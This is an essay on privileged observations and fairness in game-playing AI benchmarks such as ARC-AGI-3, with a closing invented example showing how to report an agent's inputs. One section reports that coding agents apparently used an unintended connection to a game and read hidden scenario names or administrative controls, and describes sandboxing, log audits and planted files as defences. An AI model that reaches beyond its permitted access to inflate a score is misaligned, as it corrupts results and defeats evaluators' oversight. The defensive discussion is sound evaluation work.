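Some of the rise in the official harness may have come from memory instead of vision, because a model that received images may have been able to keep more of the game's history. A text grid takes about 4,000 tokens (the units in which a model reads its input), compared with about 308 for the image. According to OpenAI, the official harness discarded the oldest messages once a conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 text frames fit.

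Two other VISTA experiments test more directly how well the model reads the picture. Adding the tool for exact colour values raised the score from 94.10 to 99.00, and rendering the same games in 3D lowered it from 99.00 to 84.12. GPT-5.6 Sol evidently read these pictures well, but less reliably than it used exact values from a flat grid.

An agent using ARC-AGI-3's official text interface would comply with a rule that bans information from outside the screen, but not with one that requires the model to interpret pixels. ARC-AGI-3 scores can support claims about exploring unfamiliar games and planning in them, but they are poor evidence about vision unless the agent received images.

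### Why ARC Prize separates harnesses

The official rules target human help more than privileged observations. At launch, every model received no tools and the same short prompt, which contained only a statement that it was playing a game, an instruction to win and an explanation of how its replies would be handled. The foundation wanted to measure how well a general-purpose model handles a new problem, not how much knowledge of the benchmark a person had built into its harness.

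*ARC-AGI-3* supports this policy with an experiment. Researchers built harnesses while looking at three public games, and the foundation then tested them on the rest of the public set. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that gains on familiar games do not carry over to unfamiliar ones. However, neither game is among the three it names as those the researchers looked at, so these two results suggest that transfer is very uneven rather than absent.

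Scores measure efficiency as well as success. For each completed level, the benchmark divides the human baseline's number of actions by the agent's and squares the result, so an agent that needs twice as many actions gets 25%. Later levels count for more.

By this measure, outside harnesses reached almost 100% on the public games during the summer and autumn of 2026. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes one that played from text alone. In that harness, Claude Opus 5 could search a log of the game and write scripts to test its ideas, and it wrote 734 scripts across the 25 games. VISTA reached 100.00 with the same model by giving it images, and did not have it write programs.

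ARC Prize lists such results on a separate community leaderboard and does not verify them by default. Keeping them separate makes sense because anyone can study the public games before designing a harness, and the foundation itself released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that their models came out after the public games, so the training data may have included those games. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 after learning from manuals that a GPT-5.6 agent had written. Such a score can show that the manuals work, but not that Gemini discovered the rules itself.

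The official harness has changed too. In July 2026, OpenAI pointed out that the harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. Keeping that reasoning, and summarizing old messages instead of deleting them, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet told The Decoder that general-purpose settings available to all users were fair if developers report the settings and the cost.

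ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* announced in September that the organization would report scores under two conditions. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also uses the model developer's own methods for preserving reasoning and summarizing long conversations. The table shows how much the score depends on the harness and on the set of games. The semi-private games are a held-out set that ARC Prize shows only to the models it tests.

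| Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Official | 7.78% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Official | 13.33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's, with preserved reasoning | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | VISTA | 99.00% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | Official | 30.16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Public | Official | 40.68% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Public | Strands Agents | 99.95% |
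| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

GPT-6 Astra gained 37 percentage points from the Provider Adapter without receiving any more facts about the games, so better memory alone can produce a gain that an outsider might attribute to privileged information.

The table also corrects a comparison by Strands Agents, which set its 99.95% on the public games against Opus 5's 30.16% on the semi-private ones. The official score on the same public games was 40.68%. The gap is still huge, but part of the difference came from the choice of games. (ARC Prize has described the relative difficulty of the two sets inconsistently. The April paper calls the public games easier, while the current testing policy calls them harder than the semi-private ones. The official scores of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fit the April description.)

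Official scores have risen quickly. The best model at launch scored 0.50%, and Karten's *Continual Harness* gives the best verified score on June 30 as 1.5%. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list does not name the harness for each entry, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 is close to the Provider Adapter result and far from the Standard one. The best models now do about as well on private games as the outside harnesses did on public games.

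### Keeping the agent away from the game's files

An agent that can only reply with a move is fairly easy to control. According to ARC Prize's documentation, the official ARC harness accepts either the name of an available action or a structured reply containing exactly one action. By default, the model cannot run code or search the web, so an outsider can verify what it received by checking only the program that sends it the frames.

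Coding agents are harder to control because they can inspect the computer they work on, and the game may be running on it. This access is especially damaging in ARC-AGI-3, where the whole test is to discover the rules. An agent that reads the game's code gets a better observation of the current state and can also learn the transition function T, which determines what every action will do.

Developers have found such problems in their own systems. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that earlier development harnesses exposed the names of public games, and that an agent had apparently used an unintended second connection to a game. After a similar incident, the developers of *Kepler* (2026), another ARC-AGI-3 agent, moved the games' code out of the agent's workspace and began flagging any recorded access to it. These cases are a reason to distrust a harness whose only protection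 is telling the agent not to look at the game's code or data.

The most direct protection is to run the agent and the game separately and let only frames and moves pass between them. Sergey Rodionov's *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes a harness that isolates the agent, blocks general internet access and removes the game's real name from everything the agent can see. An agent could use the name to look up a solution or recall one from training. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* describes similar measures but calls them engineering controls, not a formal security guarantee. A capable agent might find a way around them, or recognize a public game from its appearance.

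Separation works best with logs, which let someone check whether it held. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports an audit that found no violations of three rules: no internet, no access to a game's code or identity, and no access to other runs, other games or earlier solutions. A scan of 13,335 agent logs found no real game names, and no agent had obtained any of the games' code. The audit also found some log files left readable, though no agent had referred to them. Because the harness redacts names from its outputs, the scan shows that the anonymization worked but does not show whether the models recognized the games.

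An individual can use the same methods on a small budget. *I Played ARC-AGI-3 With My Own Method* (Kai, 2026) describes a run that won 18 of the 25 public games and cost about $280 over two days. The sandbox allowed connections only to the model and the game. An automatic checker passed all 48 recorded sessions, and a separate reviewer tried to find fault with the claim that the test was fair. Kai, the AI assistant of the writer Daniel Miessler, ran the experiment, audited it and wrote the report, so the audit was not independent. But someone else could do an independent audit using the database of actions and board states.

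Keeping test games private prevents harness designers from writing strategies for those specific games and makes it much less likely that a model has read about them. VideoGameBench keeps three of its ten test games secret on its own server, while ARC-AGI-3 has 55 semi-private games and another 55 that are fully private. Private games still need to run where the agent cannot read their files, because it could learn the rules from them.

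ARC Prize asks model providers not to retain data from its semi-private games, but acknowledges that some information may leak over time because it has to send the games to their servers. It also compares public and semi-private scores for signs of leakage. This check has become less useful for the leading models, since there is no gap between the two scores when a model gets nearly 100% on both sets.

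Published harness code lets outsiders see what the developers intended the agent to receive. The official ARC harness and the Strands Agents harness are both open source. ARC Prize chooses a few community entries to verify. It requires their code to be open, reviews it and runs the systems on semi-private games. The code doesn't show everything a coding agent did during a run, so an auditor also needs the logs. A benchmark could also plant data, as Valve did in Dota 2, to catch an agent that reads files it has no reason to open.

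If ARC Prize concludes that a submission has manipulated its results, it may remove the score, announce the removal publicly and bar the developers from future tests, permanently in the worst cases.

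## Which claims fail when an agent had privileged observations

An agent can follow every rule of a benchmark without its results supporting what its developers claim. OpenAI Five read the game state directly, so its wins are evidence that it could coordinate five heroes, but not that it could interpret the screen. A privileged observation can invalidate one claim about a result without affecting another, so readers need to know which claim the result is meant to support before they can judge it.

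In 2025, Salaudeen and colleagues built a general framework for testing AI around this idea. As *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarizes it, construct validity is whether a test measures the property it is meant to measure, content validity is whether it covers all the relevant parts of that property, and external validity is whether the result holds in other settings. A StarCraft match played from a list of units lacks construct validity as a test of vision. It is a much better test of strategy, though it misses part of strategy if the agent never had to decide where to look.

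### Five claims and three privileges

The table applies this to five common claims. "Fatal" means that only a new result, obtained without the privilege, could support the claim. "Harmless if disclosed" means that the claim stands as long as readers know about the privilege. "Dependent on measurement" means that the claim can stand only if a comparison shows that the privilege does not explain the result. "Free inspection" means that the agent receives facts without spending the time or action that a person would need to see them.

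| Claim | Hidden information | Structured observation | Free inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| It beats humans under the game's rules | Fatal: the rules hide these facts from players | Harmless if disclosed: both sides may know these facts | Dependent on measurement: looking costs a human player time |
| It plans well | Dependent on measurement: the facts may replace scouting and inference | Harmless if disclosed: misread pictures no longer obscure its planning | Dependent on measurement: choosing where to look is part of planning |
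| It perceives well | Dependent on measurement: it may have succeeded through facts that were not in the picture | Fatal: software did the reading | Harmless if disclosed, provided the extra views are pictures that it has to read |
| It learned from the screen alone | Fatal: the facts were never on the screen | Fatal: the facts arrived as data | Fatal: it never had to bring the facts onto the screen |
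| It is better than another agent | Dependent on measurement, unless both agents had it | Dependent on measurement, even if both had it: one may read lists better and the other pictures | Dependent on measurement, unless both had it: the other agent may have spent actions on looking |

"The game's rules" here means the rules about what each side may know and do, not rules about equipment, such as Valve's ban on software that reads the Dota client. To be harmless, a structured list must also contain only what the screen shows.

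*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) warns that even a large number of games can support a wrong conclusion if researchers do not track leaks of hidden information. An agent that has seen the other players' secret roles will keep winning because it knows them, so playing more games does not correct the result.

Of the five claims, "learned from the screen alone" fails most easily, because it is false even if only the critic had access to the game's state during training.

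Measurement matters because the effect of a privileged observation is hard to guess. In a comparison in *VisGym* (2026), models did better with text than with images on every task except one about matchstick equations. In the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, however, GPT-5.6 Sol did much better with images.

The effect can also depend on the controls. When Claude Opus 5.5 played *LiveCraft*'s survival stages with a keyboard and mouse, replacing its screenshots with text barely changed its score. When it acted through commands such as mining a named block, the same replacement raised its score from 32.6 to 81.0. Exact coordinates are evidently worth more to an agent that can act on them exactly. (The tools also kept a map and notes, which may account for part of the gain.)

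### Seven dimensions of fairness

Comparing agents with people raises further problems. Canaan and colleagues start from the view, common in sport, that a contest is unfair if one side gains a substantial advantage from circumstances that should not affect the game. They list seven dimensions on which a person and a machine can differ, without claiming the list is complete.

| Dimension | What a fair contest would require |
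|---|---|
| Input | The same information in the same form |
| Output | The same possible actions, with equal speed and precision |
| Experience | The same amount of practice under the same conditions |
| Knowledge | Access to the same compiled knowledge, such as books of opening moves |
| Compute | The same computational power |
| Psychological | The same exposure to fear, fatigue and other states |
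| Common-sense | The same general knowledge, such as that dragons are dangerous and coins are desirable |

All three kinds of privileged observation are problems of input. Contamination is mainly a problem of knowledge.

Contests between people usually have explicit rules about input and output, such as weight classes and separate leagues for disabled players. Other differences mostly count as skill. Spectators may praise a person who has studied more openings or can calculate further ahead, but call the same advantage unfair in a machine. Input is a sensible place to start because organizers can often equalize it without removing the skill they want to test.

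Canaan and colleagues conclude that a contest can be completely fair only if the system is essentially equivalent to a human. To match a person's common sense and psychology, a machine would need something like a human life. Programmers could imitate nervousness by adding random errors when the stakes are high, but that would defeat the purpose of building the best possible player.

Helping the human to make the contest fair has no natural stopping point. If a chess program can consult tables of openings and simulate future positions, perhaps its opponent should have the same tables and some spare boards. Taken far enough, this leads to a "human" player who lets the same program choose every move. Restricting the machine can also go too far, because critics can describe any technique as mere calculation. If they ban everything that looks unfair, no achievement by a machine will count.

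### What partial parity can show

The argument refutes only the ambitious claim that winning a single game proves human-level intelligence. Partial parity is still useful because each difference researchers remove rules out one possible explanation for the result. Once AlphaStar had to use a camera, nobody could attribute its wins to seeing the whole map in detail, even though it still received lists of units and had played far more games than any person.

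Human sport relies on partial parity too. Two boxers in the same weight class can differ in reach, experience and courage, but the weight limit rules out a large weight advantage as the reason one of them won. Canaan and colleagues still see some value in unequal benchmarks, observing that after a machine reaches a milestone, researchers often build versions with fewer advantages.

A useful test from Peter Stone and colleagues' work on robot soccer is whether the conditions preserve "the essence of the game". If robots win, most people should agree that they won at soccer and not at something that resembles it. Poker would lose its essence if one player could see every hand, but not if a program received its own cards as text. StarCraft is harder to judge, because seeing the map without moving the camera weakens the common tactic of dividing an opponent's attention.

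Under partial parity, researchers may try to offset one difference with another, for example by giving a machine exact distances because it lacks common sense. This may produce a close match, but nobody would know how much each difference contributed to the score.

Critics can also expect too much of a machine. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses "anthropofabulation", Buckner's name for judging nonhumans against an inflated idea of human ability. Professional StarCraft players sometimes miss an attack outside the camera's view. If an agent does too, its developers should compare how often it misses such attacks with how often people do, rather than expect it to catch every one.

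### The case for strict screen-only rules

Like a human player, a screen-only agent has to find the important objects in the picture. This makes its score easier to compare with a human's, especially in fast games where reading the screen is a large part of the difficulty.

A screen-only rule also keeps engineers from solving part of the problem in advance. When they choose an agent's inputs, they decide which facts matter, and they can build a good deal of knowledge about the game into that choice. Karten and colleagues complain that in earlier Pokémon runs, nobody could separate the model's ability from "hardcoded assumptions that simplified perception".

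Screen-based methods are also easier to use where no programming interface exists. Han and colleagues moved VISTA from ARC-AGI-3 to 44 browser games and 39 visual puzzles with little adaptation. On all three sets of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol did better with VISTA than with minimal harnesses. A tool that reads a game's memory would have needed new work for each game.

LiveCraft's most powerful tools, called Macro tools, illustrate how poorly specialized help can transfer. They reveal objects hidden behind others and automate jobs such as finding routes and fighting the dragon. In real-time play, they raised Claude Opus 5.5's score on the survival stages from 30.3 to 98.9. On maps made by the Minecraft community, which include mazes and parkour, they raised it only from 10.8 to 39.6, and it reached 28.4 with simpler tools. The other three systems gained less than four points on those maps when they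 switched from the simpler tools to Macro tools. Because Macro tools combine hidden information with automation, these results cannot show how well the information alone would transfer.

### The case against

If every benchmark bans structured observations, every game becomes a vision test. Fujinuma and colleagues say that playing from screenshots measures only one aspect of an agent's ability, such as image understanding. Their settings without vision can include more open-weight models.

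A strict rule can also push scores too low for researchers to learn much about planning or compare strategies, because the agents don't get far enough to use them. In LiveCraft's main screen-only setting, none of the four systems completed any of 29 tasks, and 13 of their 32 runs on the survival stages passed no checkpoint. With text, tool commands and a paused clock, each system completed between two and five of the eight stages.

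Canaan and colleagues point out that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, relied on a person to enter the position and place its stones. Adding a camera and a robotic arm would have posed interesting engineering problems, but it would not have made AlphaGo better at Go or made its match against Lee Sedol fairer.

This is a strong argument for allowing structured observations in Go, but it does not cover every privileged observation. Lee could see the whole board at a glance, so the assistant told AlphaGo nothing that Lee couldn't see. In StarCraft, an assistant who reported every visible fight at once would give the program facts that its opponent could get only by moving the camera, and one who reported units in the fog would be helping it cheat. The Go example therefore shows that seeing need not be part of a game's skill, but it does not show that searching or guessing can be left out.

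Strict screen-only rules make the most sense for claims about perception or learning from the screen, and for contests with people in which the display is part of the challenge. They are an inefficient way to test planning, because a structured observation can remove vision errors without revealing anything the game's rules hide.

### An image is not a human eye

People and machines see the screen differently even under the strictest screen-only rule. A camera records the whole screen in equal detail, as it would in the Grok 5 challenge, while the human eye sees less detail towards the edges of its view and, as Canaan and colleagues mention, has a blind spot.

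Software tools can give an agent an advantage even when all its information comes from the screen. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, VISTA let the model retrieve four frames from the previous 22 turns in a single request, so it could reconstruct a map after the board had reset. In another, the model enlarged some small blocks about 13 times to see which way they faced. On the 39 static puzzles, tools for enlarging the image and reading exact colours helped raise GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 41.0% to 63.2%, although it worked from the same pictures. "Screen-only" therefore describes where an agent's information comes from, and readers also need to know what tools the agent had for examining it.

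*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes an experiment in which Elsayed and colleagues placed a model of the human retina in front of image-recognition networks, then altered pictures of cats until the networks classified them as dogs. Ordinary networks can make such mistakes after changes too small for people to notice. To fool the networks with retinas, the researchers had to add features that also looked doglike to people. Some of the apparent difference between human and machine vision therefore came from the eye, not from later processing.

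Developers could restrict a game-playing agent in the same way, by showing it sharp detail only at a point it chooses. This would be worthwhile if the claim is that the agent sees like a person, but odd if the claim is that it can use a computer screen, because seeing the whole screen in equal detail is a real advantage of the machine.

### Performance and competence

Firestone's main argument relies on a distinction from linguistics and psychology between competence, which is what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance, which is what it does in a particular test. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support. They know something about gravity, but poor control of their hands keeps them from showing it.

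An agent that plays badly from screenshots may likewise be a good planner with poor vision. Firestone suggests three ways to make such comparisons fairer:

- Give the machine human limits. DeepMind did this when it made AlphaStar use a camera.
- Give people the machine's limits. A researcher could ask people to play ARC-AGI-3 from the rows of text that models receive.
- Adapt the task to each. People could see a picture of the board while the program receives a list of the pieces.

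Under the last approach, a structured observation can make a test of planning fairer, but it cannot support a claim about vision, because vision is then the ability being tested.

The distinction also applies to successes. Firestone lists always seeing the whole map among the advantages that could explain why some game-playing machines use strategies that seem strange to people. A player who always knows where the enemy is may look like a brilliant strategist but have little idea when to scout.

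Developers could abuse the distinction by blaming every failure on the test. Firestone proposes removing the obstacle and testing again. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English words, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim sign language instead. Nim learned some signs but never mastered the grammar, which made it more likely that he was limited by language rather than speech. Giving a game-playing agent oracle perception similarly helps test whether its failures come from something other than perception.

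Quitting early can hide an agent's ability, just as poor vision can. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest overall score in LiveCraft's main screen-only setting, but it had ended all 16 of its screen-based runs on the survival stages itself, with most of the time unused. On the long survival task with text and tool commands, it scored 7.9 in a real-time run that it quit after half an hour, and 43.4 in a paused run that it continued for the full ten hours. Poor vision therefore doesn't explain all of its low scores.

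### Breach, confound or declared condition

Giving an agent a readout of the player's coordinates is cheating in VideoGameBench because the rules forbid it. Where no rule forbids it, an unreported readout is a confound, because readers may mistake its effect for the agent's skill. If the developers report the readout, it is a legitimate test condition, and readers can limit their conclusions accordingly.

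To establish that an entrant cheated, organizers need rules and some way to check compliance. The PokéAgent Challenge required entrants to interact with Pokémon Emerald only through the challenge's official interface and to provide logs that the organizers could inspect for cheating. An agent could use the information that the interface supplied, but an entrant who secretly opened another channel to the game would have broken the rules.

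Confounds can arise without anyone meaning to cheat. In *CausalGame* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about cause and effect, some agents found the internal name of the scenario they were playing. Survival on those trials rose by 9 to 28 points, depending on the model, and by 18.5 on average. One agent inferred from a single field name that conditions would change later in the game, which it was supposed to discover from data. The developers then hid the names and blocked the agents' access to administrative controls.

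Disclosing a leak promptly limits the damage. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* describes the leaks in an earlier ARC-AGI-3 harness and the changes that closed them, so readers can treat results from the earlier and revised harnesses separately.

The PokéAgent Challenge asked teams to state whether their agents received raw pixels, processed game state or privileged information, and to describe the rest of their set-up. After community feedback, the organizers based the main ranking only on raw performance and used these descriptions for separate awards. The winner was therefore the fastest complete system, and may not have had the least help.

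Disclosing a breach of the rules does not excuse it. A player who announces a map hack at the start of a tournament match is still cheating. Disclosure also does not make a false claim true, so a team that lists coordinates among its agent's inputs should not call the agent screen-only.

### A reporting checklist

Developers could prevent most of these misunderstandings by reporting four things:

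1. **Every input field.** List each value or image that reaches the agent, including those that only its tools or helper programs receive.
2. **Its source.** State whether it comes from the rendered image, an official interface, the game's memory or a person.
3. **Its use.** State whether the agent receives it during training, during play or both.
4. **A run with it removed.** Report the score without the field and the number of games behind it.

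The list should identify the versions of the model, harness and game. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, holds that evidence supports a claim only for the configuration, conditions and period that produced it. It recommends recording the model, prompts, tools, memory and other components with each claim, and deciding in advance which changes call for a new test.

A run that removes information to test its effect should change nothing else. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tested language models on Chinese chess, and their average success rate fell from 4.15% to 1.82% when they received restricted observations. But the prompt had changed too. On positions that GPT-5.5 had previously solved, it won 39.7% of trials with board updates and extra commands, and 38.1% without them when the prompt stayed the same. It won only 9.5% in the original restricted setting,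 so most of the apparent effect of losing the information came from something else.

An agent trained with a particular input may also fail simply because that input is missing. Its developers should train a new version without the input, as DeepMind did when it compared AlphaStar with and without a camera. They should also remove related inputs together, since one may make up for the loss of another.

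### The checklist applied to an invented result

This example is invented. A team announces that its agent, Heron, "beats humans from the screen" at a real-time strategy game with a fog of war. Heron won 150 of 200 games (75%) against a panel of experienced players. The team trained a new version of Heron for each removal run, and the team's checklist gives the following details.

| Input field | Source | Used in | Wins without it, out of 200 |
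|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Rendered image | Training and play | Not tested |
| Type and health of units on camera | Game interface | Training and play | 148 |
| Positions of visible units off camera | Game interface | Training and play | 136 |
| Positions of enemy units in the fog | Game memory | Training and play | 146 |
| Full game state, for the critic | Simulator | Training only | Not tested |

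The positions in the fog are hidden information, so the 150 wins cannot show that Heron beats humans under the game's rules. Heron wins only four fewer games without those positions, but this doesn't show that they hardly mattered, because it still receives the positions of visible units outside the camera's view and can use either list to detect an approaching attack. When the team removes both lists, Heron wins 104 of 200 games, or 52%. The margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so this is no evidence that Heron is better than its opponents. It does suggest that Heron plans about as well as its opponents when it has neither list.

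The team then also removes the list of units on camera, so Heron has only the screenshot during play. It wins 98 games. Heron can evidently read the screenshot well enough to compete, a respectable result that the original announcement obscured. The team still cannot say that Heron learned from the screen alone, because its critic received the full game state during training.

A rival agent won 110 of 200 games against the same panel using only screenshots. Heron's headline score is 40 wins higher, but when Heron also plays from screenshots alone, it wins 12 fewer games than the rival. That gap is six percentage points, with a margin of error of about ten, so these games do not show which agent is better.
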